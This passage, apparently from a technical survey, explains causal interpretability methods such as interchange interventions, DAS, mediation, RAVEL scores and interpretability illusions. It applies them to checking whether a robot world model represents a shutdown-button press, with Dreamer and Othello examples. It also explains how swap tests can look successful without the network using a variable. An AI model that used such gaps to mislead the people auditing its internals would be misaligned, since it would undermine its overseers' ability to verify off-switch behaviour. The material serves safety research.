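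Trinley, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, used Boundless DAS on a question similar to the one about the press. A language model reads about a technician and the pronoun the technician uses, sometimes followed by sentences about someone with a different pronoun, then chooses a pronoun for the technician. It could retrieve the technician's pronoun, repeat the latest pronoun, or rely on a stereotype about technicians. Retrieval and repetition both scored 100% in Gemma-2-9B on mixed pairs, where the three explanations often predict the same pronoun. The researchers then built datasets that separated each explanation from the other two and retrained the alignments on them. Retrieval scored 52% and repetition 70% on the datasets meant to isolate them.

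They also applied each learned rotation, without retraining, to the datasets for the other explanations. Retrieval and stereotype behaved like one overlapping subspace, and repetition was distinct. Engineers could test a press rotation in the same way on pairs where only the operator and the alarm differ. The swap should never change the halt prediction on these pairs. N1's class-means direction fails this test. With $(0, 0, 0)$ as the base and $(0, 1, 1)$ as the source, the press coordinate rises to 0.70 and N1 predicts a halt, although neither run contains a press.

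*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) trains the network itself, adjusting its weights until its responses to swaps match the high-level model's. Engineers who found no press variable could try to create one this way, but the choice of pairs would matter just as much.

### Total, indirect and direct effects

IIA counts right and wrong predictions, so it cannot show that a latent carries only part of the press's influence. Mediation analysis, a method from causal statistics, measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable.

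Let $x$ be an input without a press and $x'$ the same scene with one. Let $Y$ be the network's probability of a halt, and write $Y(x, Z \leftarrow x')$ for its value when the network runs on $x$ with the latent $Z$ taken from $x'$. Following the definitions in *Causal Abstraction*, the three effects are:

$$\text{Total} = Y(x') - Y(x)$$

$$\text{Indirect} = Y(x, Z \leftarrow x') - Y(x)$$

$$\text{Direct} = Y(x') - Y(x, Z \leftarrow x')$$

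An ordinary swap measures the indirect effect, and the indirect and direct effects add up to the total effect. Suppose a press raises the probability of a halt from 0.05 to 0.95, and swapping $Z$ alone raises it to 0.80. The total effect is 0.90, of which 0.75 passes through $Z$ and 0.15 reaches the prediction some other way, perhaps through a stored frame or a second copy of the press. Under IIA, this swap would count as a complete success.

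In N1, a press has a total effect of 1, all of it through the press coordinate. In N2, the total effect is 0, since pressing the button without changing the operator or the alarm does not change the prediction. Engineers can discover this by changing only the press in the input, before they examine the network's internals. They would miss it if they compared an empty, silent room with a press that had both correlates present. N2's prediction would then change from 0 to 1 entirely through the latent "$O$ and $A$", which would look like a perfect mediator of the press.

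The result also depends on which run is the base. Suppose a network stores two copies of the press and predicts a halt if either copy is 1. Copying one of them from a run with a press into a run without one makes the network predict a halt, so the indirect effect is 1. Copying "not pressed" into a run with a press changes nothing, because the other copy is still 1. If the network instead required both copies to be 1, the first swap would change nothing and the second would remove the predicted halt. Averaged over the two directions, swapping one copy scores 50% in either network on pairs where $B$ differs. Reporting the directions separately reveals the second copy, and swapping both copies together would confirm it.

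### Leaving the operator and the alarm unchanged

Swapping N1's entire latent scored 100% in every column of the table, but it doesn't show where in the latent the press is represented. The swap produces the right halt prediction, but it also copies everything else from the source. If the room is empty in the base and occupied in the source, N1 will predict an operator in the next frame. A class-means swap can have the same fault, as a class-means push does. An isolation test checks for such side effects in the network's own predictions, whereas Canby and colleagues measured selectivity with validation probes.

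*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built around this test, covering facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. For example, a researcher copies a feature for "continent" from a run on a text about Tokyo into a run on the prompt "Paris is in the continent of". The model should then answer "Asia", but after the same swap into a run on "People in Paris speak", it should still answer "French".

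The benchmark scores both requirements. For a feature $F$ that should stand for attribute $A^*$, Cause is the share of swaps after which the model gives the source's value of $A^*$. Iso is the share after which it still gives the base's value of another attribute, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is their mean:

$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

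For the press, Cause is the IIA, and Iso is the average for the operator and the alarm. On all separated pairs, N1's press direction scores 100% on both. Swapping the entire latent scores 100% on Cause and 50% on Iso, for an overall 75%. The class-means direction scores 62.5% on Cause and 81.3% on Iso, for an overall 71.9%. Swapping the entire latent scores higher overall than the class-means direction only because its Iso includes pairs where the base and the source agree. When the operator differs, swapping the entire latent always changes the prediction about the operator. Engineers should therefore report Cause and Iso separately, and calculate each on pairs where the variable being scored differs.

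These are the overall scores that Huang and colleagues measured on the language model Llama2-7B, using each method's best layer:

| Method | How it chooses what to swap | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entire latent | No choice | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder | Learns features without labels, then selects with a classifier | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Adversarial probe | Finds directions that predict the attribute | 48.8% | 50.9% |
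| DAS | Trains on swaps for the target attribute | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | Also trains on swaps that should change nothing | 60.1% | 65.6% |

Training on swaps worked better than fitting a probe, and adding the isolation requirement to the training helped further. Larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso. In a world model, multi-task DAS would train on swaps so that the halt prediction takes its value from the source, while the predictions about the operator and the alarm keep their values from the base.

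None of the five methods that trained on labels or swaps separated country from language or latitude from longitude. This isn't necessarily a flaw in the methods, because changing a city's country should also change the language people speak there. Likewise, if pressing the button turns off the lights, a correct swap should also change the predicted lighting. The isolation test should therefore cover the operator, and the alarm if it isn't wired to the button, but not the lights or the log entry.

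A latent can also be isolated because it has lost most of the variable it should represent. *Bucketing the Good Apples* applied multi-task DAS to the "language" attribute of cities in Llama-3.1-8B, and the learned subspace had an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out pairs. Swaps succeeded about 98% of the time within groups of mainly English-speaking or Spanish-speaking cities, where the correct answer rarely changed, and usually failed between cities with different languages.

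Engineers need separated pairs as well as the isolation test because a swap in N2 can pass that test despite the model's fault. Swapping N2's operator and alarm coordinates together changes the predictions about both correlates, so this swap fails the test. But N2 must combine the two coordinates at some later layer. Swapping only the combined result there changes the halt prediction but not the predictions about the operator or the alarm, so this swap passes perfectly. Separated pairs still reveal the fault, because the second swap's IIA is 92.5% on ordinary pairs but 50% on separated ones.

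## High swap scores that do not show use

Separated pairs reveal N2's fault if engineers swap a latent that N2 uses, but may not if the engineers learn the swap through training. DAS searches for any direction along which swapping makes the network's outputs match the high-level model's, and such a direction can exist without carrying a variable the network uses. A high IIA from a learned swap therefore needs separate checks.

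### A pathway that only the swap opens

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, described how a swap can change an output by a route that the network normally leaves idle. Their smallest example is a network that takes a number $x$ and returns it:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 2h_2 + h_3$$

The third coordinate carries $x$ to the output. The first coordinate also equals $x$ but has no effect on the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second would affect the output if it varied, but it is 0 for every input, so they call it dormant.

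Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping the third coordinate gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as it should. Swapping either of the other two coordinates alone leaves the output at 1, but swapping along the direction halfway between them, $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, also gives 5. The two runs differ by $4/\sqrt{2}$ along this direction, so the swap adds (2, 2, 0) to the base latent. The result is (3, 2, 1), and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The difference between the runs comes from the disconnected coordinate, but the swap also changes the dormant coordinate, which affects the output.

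The same thing can happen in N2. Suppose N2 has an unused trace $T$, which equals $B$, and a coordinate $D$, which is 0 in every run. Its later layers compute a halt score by adding $2D$ to 1 if the operator and the alarm are both present, and to 0 otherwise. They predict a halt if the score is above 0.5. Swapping along the direction halfway between $T$ and $D$ from a run with a press into a run without one raises $D$ to 0.5. This raises the score by 1, so N2 predicts a halt. The opposite swap lowers the score by 1, so N2 does not predict a halt.

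This swap has an IIA of 100% on separated pairs where $B$ differs. It also passes the isolation test, since it does not change the operator and alarm coordinates. But pressing the button never changes N2's prediction. The only bad score is an IIA of 50% on separated pairs where $B$ is the same in both runs, because there the swap does nothing and N2 makes its usual errors.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the effect in GPT-2, again using sentences in which the model has to work out that John gave something to Mary. They trained DAS directions for the order of the two names, at two places in layer 8. One was inside the MLP, a block that processes each word's activations separately. Earlier work had found that this MLP matters little for the task. The other was the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. They measured the percentage by which each swap reduced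 the model's preference for its original answer. A reduction of 100% means that the preference is gone on average, and a larger reduction means that it has reversed.

| Latent swapped | Reduction in preference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP, learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP, entire latent | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
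| Residual stream, learned direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream, entire latent | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect without the part that doesn't affect the next step, while the residual-stream direction kept most of its effect. The MLP has 3,072 hidden activations but outputs only 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected from the output. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the effect didn't depend on anything the MLP had learned. They expect such directions in most MLP layers between two communicating parts of a network. They recommend searching in the residual stream instead and checking any direction by more than its effect on the final output.

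### The dispute over the word "illusion"

Makelov and colleagues called this an interpretability illusion. *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) rejects the label and argues that such directions reflect the geometry of a network's representations.

They argue that the test of removing the disconnected part also rejects good directions. In the three-coordinate network, a change along (0, −1, 2) has no effect on the output because the two contributions cancel. The third coordinate's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a part that has no effect on the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along the remainder alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, only 20% of the intended change.

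The 20% figure for the good direction assumes that its remainder stays at its shortened length of 0.45. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 restores the full effect of 5. Rescaling the misleading direction's remainder does the same, because this output responds to only one direction of the latent. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the good one. The test therefore cannot identify the good direction in this network with or without rescaling, so the objection holds here.

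Wu and colleagues also point out that the MLP swap changed only 4.2% of answers, which they would read as a failure to find anything. In their own rerun, IIA was about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. A large reduction in preference can leave the answer unchanged. For example, if a probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference has halved but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a component can matter even if it doesn't change the answer alone, because three components with effects of that size would change it together.

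In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues made GPT2-XL name one landmark's city when asked about another landmark. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. The hypothesis the experiment supported, "return the source's answer", was also trivial, since it describes any network that answers the source correctly.

The criticism of the scores is fair, and nobody who relied on IIA would have trusted the MLP direction. But a low score in GPT-2 doesn't limit how high the score can go elsewhere, and in N2 a strong enough dormant coordinate raises it to 100%. Part of the disagreement is about interpretation, since Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP might contain two real representations whose effects cancel, though they think this unlikely. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the paper it answers,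 *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). An engineer building an off switch doesn't have to settle the question. If the unaltered N2 predicts the same thing with and without a press, it is unfit for the design, even if a swap can change its prediction.

### Alignment maps that can fit any rule

DAS only rotates the latent, but the definition of an alignment map allows any invertible function. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom can make causal abstraction empty. With no limit on the map, any network can be aligned perfectly to any algorithm for its task, provided that:

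- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs produce different latents at every layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some latent that would produce it.
- The algorithm's variables fit into the network's layers in the right order.
- The network already performs the task correctly.

An unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. Since every input has its own latent, the map can identify the input and write the value of each high-level variable into a separate block. A swap then combines blocks from two runs. The inverse map can send that combination to any latent that produces the required output, and the third condition guarantees that one exists, so the output follows the high-level rule after a swap only because of the map. Without a swap, the map and its inverse cancel and the network gives its ordinary answer, so that answer must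 already be right.

N2 as first described doesn't meet the second condition, because a press alone doesn't change its latent. A network with a camera input might well meet it, since some trace of the button's pixels could remain in every layer even if nothing uses that trace.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps, using small reversible neural networks, on Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was again to choose between two names. Language models with random weights could not do the task, yet IIA reached 100% at every size. The maps also worked, though less well, on the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, which never learn the task. So perfect alignment was possible in practice even where the theorem's last condition failed.

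Restricting the map to rotations keeps it from acting as a lookup table. A rotation can only choose directions the latent already has, so it can't assign a separate result to every combination of inputs. In the 410-million-parameter model, which began to learn the task around training step 3,000, an eight-layer map scored nearly 100% throughout training. The linear map approached 100% only in the fully trained model, and its score roughly followed the model's own accuracy.

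If the map must be linear, it may miss a variable that the network encodes non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how flexible the map should be, and they call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Even a linear map can give a misleading score. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, and the misleading swap in N2 is linear.

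They suggest that generalization should count for more. The theorem proves that a perfect map exists, but not that training on limited data will find one that works on new inputs. IIA was low when they used different names for training and testing, but the maps did well on new sentences when the names overlapped, so holding out examples at random would not have revealed the problem. For a press, engineers should hold out whole rooms, operators and alarm sounds.

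### Latents that no real run produces

A swap joins parts of two latents, and the result may be unlike anything the network computes on its own. Suppose the natural latents fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre, outside the disc. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that, with enough swaps, this happens for almost any shape except a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates.

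The paper also compares natural latents with latents altered by three common methods, including Boundless DAS. With all three, the altered latents differed more from the natural ones than natural samples differed from one another. This was true even of interventions with high accuracy, so high accuracy doesn't show that an altered latent is natural.

Some of these departures are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the latent by a matrix $W$, any change $v$ with $Wv = 0$ has no effect. A change can also be harmless when later layers depend only on whether a coordinate is above a threshold. N1 predicts a halt for any press coordinate above 0.5, so 1.12 gives the same prediction as 1.

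Other departures are harmful. An unnatural latent can open a hidden pathway that produces the predicted output for the wrong reason, as happens when the swap in N2 moves $D$ away from 0. It can also change behaviour that the test doesn't examine. For example, a swap might give the right halt prediction in every test room but make the network predict a power cut in a room that the engineers didn't test.

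The harm depends on what the researcher wants to claim. A change that $W$ cancels does not affect the layer's output, but it can still alter each weight's contribution, so it would mislead someone studying those weights.

Engineers can measure how far a swapped latent is from the nearest natural one, but the result depends on which latents they count as natural. In N1, a correct press swap from $(1, 1, 1)$ into $(0, 0, 0)$ gives $(1, 0, 0)$, the latent of a remote press. The 1,000 recorded cases contain no remote presses, so the nearest latent among them is at distance 1. The class-means swap on the same pair gives $(1.12, 0.93, 0.92)$, only 0.16 from the latent of an ordinary press. Against these cases, the correct swap looks about six times as unnatural as the contaminated class-means swap. Against the separated test set, the correct swap's distance is 0 and the class-means swap's is still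 0.16.

The paper's remedy is an auxiliary loss, an extra term in the training objective that penalizes swaps that produce latents far from natural ones. This loss reduced the departures without lowering accuracy when it was added to Boundless DAS on a language model with 7 billion parameters. A second version applies the penalty only to the directions that represent high-level variables, and improved the results of swaps on unfamiliar inputs in synthetic tasks. The paper presents this as a first step. The penalty discourages harmless departures as well as harmful ones, and if engineers calculated it from the 1,000 cases, it would also discourage the correct press swap.

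### Effects larger than the whole latent's

Whole-state patching swaps the entire latent at a chosen place. Because it involves no training, its effect shows what the network itself passes on from that place. Swapping only a learned part of the latent often has a larger effect than swapping all of it. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain why.

Let $\Delta$ be the source latent minus the base latent, and let $g$ be the gradient of the output score, which says how fast the score rises as the latent moves in each direction. To first order, ignoring curvature in the network's response, swapping along a direction $d$ of length 1 changes the score by

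$$e(d) = (g \cdot d)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

Over a complete set of perpendicular directions, these effects add up to $g \cdot \Delta$, the effect of whole-state patching. The effect along one direction can therefore exceed the whole-state effect only if the other directions' combined effect has the opposite sign.

In N1, swapping from $(1, 1, 1)$ into $(0, 0, 0)$ along the class-means direction raises the press coordinate to 1.12, while swapping the entire latent raises it to 1, because the rest of the latent contributes −0.12. The class-means swap gives the larger number because it converts part of the difference in operator and alarm into a higher press coordinate, not because it isolates the press better than the press's own direction, which gives exactly 1.

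When the output responds to one direction for every pair, the largest possible average effect of a single direction, as a multiple of the whole-state effect, is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\cos\theta}\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the direction the output responds to and the average change in the latent. Over ordinary pairs with a press in the source and none in the base, N1's latent changes on average by $(1, 0.83, 0.82)$, which is 49° from the press direction. The maximum is 1.27. The direction that achieves it has components of 0.91 on the press, 0.30 on the operator and 0.29 on the alarm. An objective that rewards a larger effect would therefore prefer this mixture to the true press direction, whose average is 1. Over separated pairs, the average change is along the press direction itself, so $\theta$ is 0 and the mixture has no advantage.

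DAS usually trains with cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the network becomes more confident in the desired output, so training favors larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this in 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They began at the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has the same effect as replacing the entire input. DAS with cross-entropy exceeded that effect in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median for each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times the whole-state effect. When they changed only the loss, to squared error with the effect of replacing the input as its target, the typical result was within 3% of that target.

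They also tested places inside six smaller models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 places that the input change affected. At 4,300 of them, whole-state patching had no significant positive effect, although DAS's effects there were mostly small. Training DAS with a squared error to match the whole-state effect at each place again removed most of the excess.

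Over half of the excess depended on attention heads. A learned direction can make a later position attend to one that would otherwise get almost no attention. The same effect could occur in world models that use attention, such as IRIS.

On CausalGym, a benchmark for methods that locate linguistic variables, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's measurements in six models and found that whole-state patching did not produce the extra effect at the places DAS had chosen. DAS's higher scores were therefore not evidence that it had found better places.

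IIA can hide the excess because it measures only whether the output is right. In N1, the true press direction, the entire latent and the mixture all score 100% on ordinary pairs. Engineers should therefore record the change in the halt score as well as the prediction.

### The three-step check

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend the following steps for any learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same place, with a confidence interval. Do this for the place alone and for what it adds when patched together with one other part of the same layer, and use the larger.
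2. Divide the learned effect by this reference. If the ratio is clearly above 1, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as extra evidence about the place.
3. If the reference is not clearly above zero but the learned effect is, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the place.

They also advise repeating the learned swap with attention held at its values from the base run, to see how much of the effect depends on attention. In one example, a model judged a film review that contained the word "cherished". At one layer, swapping along the learned direction at that word had 8.5 times the effect of patching the whole state, and holding attention fixed removed 89% of the swap's effect.

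The network needs two copies of the press to agree before it predicts a halt, so patching one copy alone has no effect. The second measurement in step 1 still credits that copy.

The check measures only the size of an effect, so a direction can pass without representing the right variable. Over ordinary pairs, N1's class-means direction has an average effect of exactly 1, the same as whole-state patching, even though it is 49° from the press direction. Makelov and colleagues' misleading direction also passes in the three-coordinate network, where patching it and patching the whole latent both give 5. A ratio above 1 doesn't prove that a direction is wrong, either. The residual-stream direction in GPT-2 had a larger effect than the entire residual stream (140.7% against 123.6%), but Makelov and colleagues had good independent evidence for it.

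Tanyel and Ayvaz propose a stricter definition of causal abstraction that would require the network itself to produce the effect at the place being tested. The requirement would also exclude many of the perfect alignments that Sutter and colleagues found in untrained networks. How to build it into the theory is still an open question.

### Controls for a press latent

Engineers should run whole-state patching on pairs that differ only in the press. In the version of N2 with $T$ and $D$, if the source also adds an operator and an alarm, whole-state patching and the misleading swap each raise the halt score by 1, so their ratio looks perfect. If only the press differs, whole-state patching doesn't change the score, but the misleading swap still raises it by 1.

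These are the results for N1's true press direction and N2's misleading one:

| Test | N1 | N2 with $T$ and $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| IIA, separated pairs where $B$ differs | 100% | 100% |
| IIA, separated pairs where $B$ is the same | 100% | 50% |
| Whole-state patching, only the press differs | Halt prediction changes | No change |
| Distance from the nearest natural latent when $B$ differs | 0 | 0.71 |

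The distances are computed from latents in the separated test set. The size of a swap cannot replace these distances, because a swap along one direction never moves the latent farther than whole-state patching does. Even a small swap can move a coordinate such as $D$ to a value it never has in real runs.

Another control repeats the entire search on a network with the same architecture but random weights. It should use the same kind of alignment map, the same pairs and the same number of training steps. If the press score is nearly as high on the random network, the original score reflects what the map can do more than what the trained network has learned. Engineers can also randomize a single layer, as Makelov and colleagues did, to test whether a direction depends on that layer's training.

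Researchers should also train a swap for a deliberately wrong high-level model, such as "halt if the walls are blue". This swap can succeed even in N1. Suppose N1 encodes wall colour twice as strongly as the press, along a perpendicular direction, and the halt prediction does not depend on wall colour. Swapping along the direction halfway between wall colour and press makes the predicted halt follow the source's wall colour on every pair where the colours differ. For example, if nobody has pressed the button in either run and only the source has blue walls, the swap raises the press coordinate from 0 to 1. The press direction is active in N1, but it acts as a dormant direction on that pair because the press doesn't vary.

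An IIA of 100% for the press on pairs where $B$ differs would not be convincing evidence that the model uses the press if blue walls also scored 100% on pairs where the colour differs. Whole-state patching distinguishes the press from the walls in N1, because changing only the press reverses the halt prediction, while changing only the walls has no effect on it.

Finally, engineers should leave some combinations of press, operator and alarm out of the swap's training. The remote press is a good choice because no swap among the other seven combinations reveals the slightly tilted direction that DAS could learn from ordinary pairs. Repeating the training with a different combination left out each time shows whether the result depends on that choice.

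## Testing a world model that predicts many steps ahead

N1 and N2 each made one prediction from one latent. A model used for planning has to predict a long series of steps, called a rollout, in which each step starts from the state the previous one produced. The model's own dynamics may therefore preserve a swapped press, change its form or erase it, so a swap can change the next prediction but disappear two steps later.

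### Inside a Dreamer-style model

Dreamer is a reinforcement-learning agent that learns a world model and then practises inside it. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe its third version. At each time step $t$, the world model works as follows:

1. A recurrent network computes a state $h_t$ from the previous state, the previous stochastic latent and the previous action. This state is the model's memory.
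2. An encoder takes the camera image $x_t$ together with $h_t$ and draws a stochastic latent $z_t$, which describes the current scene.
3. A dynamics predictor guesses $z_t$ from $h_t$ alone, without the image.
4. Separate output networks, called heads, read $h_t$ and $z_t$. One predicts the reward, one predicts whether the episode continues (1) or ends (0), and one reconstructs the image.

In symbols, the first three steps are:

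$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\hat z_t \mid h_t)$$

While the agent acts in the real environment, the encoder supplies $z_t$. In an imagined rollout, the predictor's prediction $\hat z_t$ replaces it, and the recurrent network uses $\hat z_t$ to compute the next state. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (Wong, 2026) points out that no real observation corrects the model during this process. In one demonstration, Dreamer received five images and the full list of actions, then predicted the next 45 images.

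The reward and continuation heads let the agent evaluate a rollout without producing any images. Leaving out Dreamer's separate estimate of rewards beyond the end of the rollout, the return from step $t$ is

$$R_t = r_t + \gamma\, c_t\, R_{t+1}$$

where $r_t$ is the predicted reward, $c_t$ is the continuation flag and $\gamma = 0.997$ discounts later rewards slightly. If a task pays 1 at every step forever, the return is about 333. If the flag is 0 at the first step, the return is 1, because the zero cancels everything that follows.

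### Where and when to swap the press

A press enters the model through an image, so it appears first in $z_t$. One step later, the recurrent network can store it in $h_{t+1}$. If the operator then blocks the camera's view of the button, only the recurrent state can carry information about the press forward.

Suppose we give N1 a state of this kind, with a press coordinate $H$ in the recurrent state and another, $Z$, in the stochastic latent. At each step, $H$ takes the previous value of $Z$. The encoder sets $Z$ from the image, and the predictor sets it from $H$. In a run where the button stays up, engineers change $Z$ from 0 to 1 at step $t$:

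| Step | $H$ and $Z$ if images keep arriving | $H$ and $Z$ if images stop |
|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| $t+1$ | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| $t+2$ | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |

If the model keeps receiving images, the encoder detects the raised button at step $t+1$ and sets $Z$ back to 0, and a step later no trace of the swap is left. This correction is right, since the camera shows that nobody has pressed the button. But an engineer who checked the predictions at step $t+2$ might conclude that N1 doesn't use its press latent. Hiding the button from the camera may not help, because an image of the agent still moving is also evidence against a press. The engineers should therefore make the swap just after the encoder has processed the last image, then let the model continue without further images.

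Researchers should also swap both parts of the state, because $H$ and $Z$ can each hold a copy of the information about the press, and changing only one may have no lasting effect. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists two variants, TransDreamer and STORM, that replace the recurrent network with a transformer. In those models, the swap must also include the stored earlier steps.

Dreamer samples its stochastic latent, so two rollouts from the same state can differ. Engineers can therefore use the same actions and random draws with and without the swap, and repeat the comparison with many sets of draws. Hafner and colleagues mix 1% of a uniform distribution into every prediction of the stochastic latent, so no value is certain. If a model stored the press only in a two-valued part of that latent, sampling would have a 0.5% chance of flipping it at each step, or about a 6% chance over twelve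 steps.

Before any swap, the engineers should check that the model can remember a real press. They show it a run in which someone presses the button, then stop the images and check whether the rollout still reflects the press. Dreamer's training doesn't guarantee that it will. The training pushes the dynamics predictor to match the encoder, but this part of it has no effect when the mismatch is below 1 nat (about 1.44 bits). If the encoder is sure of a press and the predictor gives it even odds, that adds only 0.69 nats. Training may never correct this error if the predictor gets nearly everything else right and the button stays in view, so that the encoder can detect the press from each new image.

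Copying all of $h_t$ and $z_t$ from a source run is a useful check on the software. With the same actions and random draws, the resulting rollout must match the source's exactly, because it depends on nothing else. To test whether the model uses its representation of the press, we swap only the part of the state that is supposed to contain that representation.

### What a swapped press should change

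Pressing the shutdown button has lasting consequences, so engineers can examine the model's whole rollout instead of a single halt prediction. Suppose a robot moves one tile per step and earns a reward of 1 for each step it works. After a press, it stands still for ten steps and then the episode ends. In the base run, nobody presses the button.

| Prediction | Base rollout | With the press swapped in | What else could cause the change |
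|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between the robot's positions after ten steps of "left" and ten of "right" | 20 tiles | 0 tiles | A jammed wheel |
| Task reward per step | 1 | 0 | A finished task |
| Continuation flag at the tenth step | 1 | 0 | A time limit |
| Button in the image | Up | Down | A press of a disconnected button |
| Operator and alarm at the moment of the swap | As in the base | As in the base | |

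The first row needs two rollouts from the same swapped state, with different actions. A single rollout in which the robot stands still is weak evidence, because the robot might have stood still anyway. If both rollouts predict the same future, the model is predicting that actions no longer have any effect.

The continuation head learns from how the engineers labelled the ends of episodes. *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020) describes a similar head in Dreamer's second version, which estimates the probability that an episode ends. If every training episode ended at the press, the model might predict the end correctly, but it would have no training data for the steps after a press. Its predicted images and rewards for those steps would be meaningless, and the first two rows of the table would be untestable. If the recordings never ended after a press, the correct flag would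 stay at 1. Every row is testable here because the recordings include ten steps of standing still after the press.

The last row is strictly correct only at the moment of the swap. A real operator may walk over to the robot after switching it off, so the correct prediction for the operator can change later in the rollout. For those steps, engineers can rerun the same scene in a simulator with the press added and compare the two futures.

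### One head may use the press while another ignores it

Each head can draw on a different part of the state. In a hypothetical network N3, the continuation head reads the press coordinate and the reward head reads "$O$ and $A$". On separated pairs where $B$ differs, swapping the press makes the continuation prediction correct every time. The swap never changes the reward prediction, which is correct in half of these pairs by luck. On ordinary pairs where $B$ differs, the reward prediction is correct in 7.5%.

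Engineers could say that N3 uses the press to predict the end of an episode, but not that it uses the press to predict reward. They should report IIA separately for each head, because a combined score can hide errors in predicted reward. If the flag drops to 0 at the press, the return leaves out every later reward, including the wrongly predicted ones. These errors matter a great deal for utility indifference, since the compensation $C$ is a difference between expected utilities.

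### Othello and video models

Othello-GPT is the best-known early case of probing a model's learned representation of a world and then editing it. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model on 20 million random legal Othello games, written as lists of moves. The training data included no boards, but the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. Nonlinear probes on the model's activations classified each square as empty, black or white with an error rate as low as 1.7%.

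The researchers then adjusted the activations until the probe gave a different reading for one square. They compared the model's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The model made 0.12 errors per position on average, against 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, it made an average of 0.06 errors with the edit and 2.59 without it, so it can't have been recalling similar positions from training.

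Later layers could also overwrite their edits. In one example, they flipped a disc in one layer, but the probe detected the original disc again in the next layer. That layer still had access to information that the edit hadn't changed, much as a world model has access to the next image. They therefore repeated the edit in every layer from a chosen one onward.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, got similar results by adding a linear probe's direction at each layer, using the "mine" and "yours" labels described earlier. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per position, and removing one left 0.02. But late in the game, the model often identified the legal moves correctly at a layer before the whole board became readable. Editing the board in those cases still worked, leaving 0.112 errors per position.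 Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model has more than one circuit for finding legal moves. A world model could likewise use a press latent and also have a shortcut that bypasses it.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the probing to seven language models and found that they too had learned the board layout. However, the editing experiments scored only the next move, and Zhang's experiment on IRIS likewise measured only an immediate change in prediction.

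*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (Liu and Chen, 2026) describes two 2026 studies of networks trained on video. Joseph and colleagues combined probes with ablations and found that a model can represent the direction of motion across a whole population of activations instead of in one coordinate. A press latent might be just as spread out, and a search for a single direction would then miss part of it. Alam used a probe's direction to steer a video network's judgments of whether a scene was physically plausible. Liu and Chen accept that such work shows physical information can be read and steered, but argue that it does not show whether an edited state can produce the intended future by itself.

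### A velocity edit that lasted twelve steps

Liu and Chen tested this on a simulated world of two discs that move around a square arena and bounce off each other and the walls. Their model is recurrent, with a state of 192 numbers. It receives noisy positions and velocities, not images, and predicts the eight numbers that describe the discs. It is deterministic and has no reward or continuation head.

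The model receives observations of the discs for five steps, none for the next two, and one more at the eighth. At that step, the researchers edit the model's state to change one velocity component of one disc. The model then predicts twelve more steps without further observations or edits.

They first checked that the model could predict the changed future when they gave it the new velocity as an ordinary observation. It could. They then built the edit in three stages:

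1. For 1,024 pairs of runs that differed only in the velocity change, they subtracted the model's original state from its state with the change.
2. They found the few directions that accounted for most of these differences. The number of directions is the rank, $r$.
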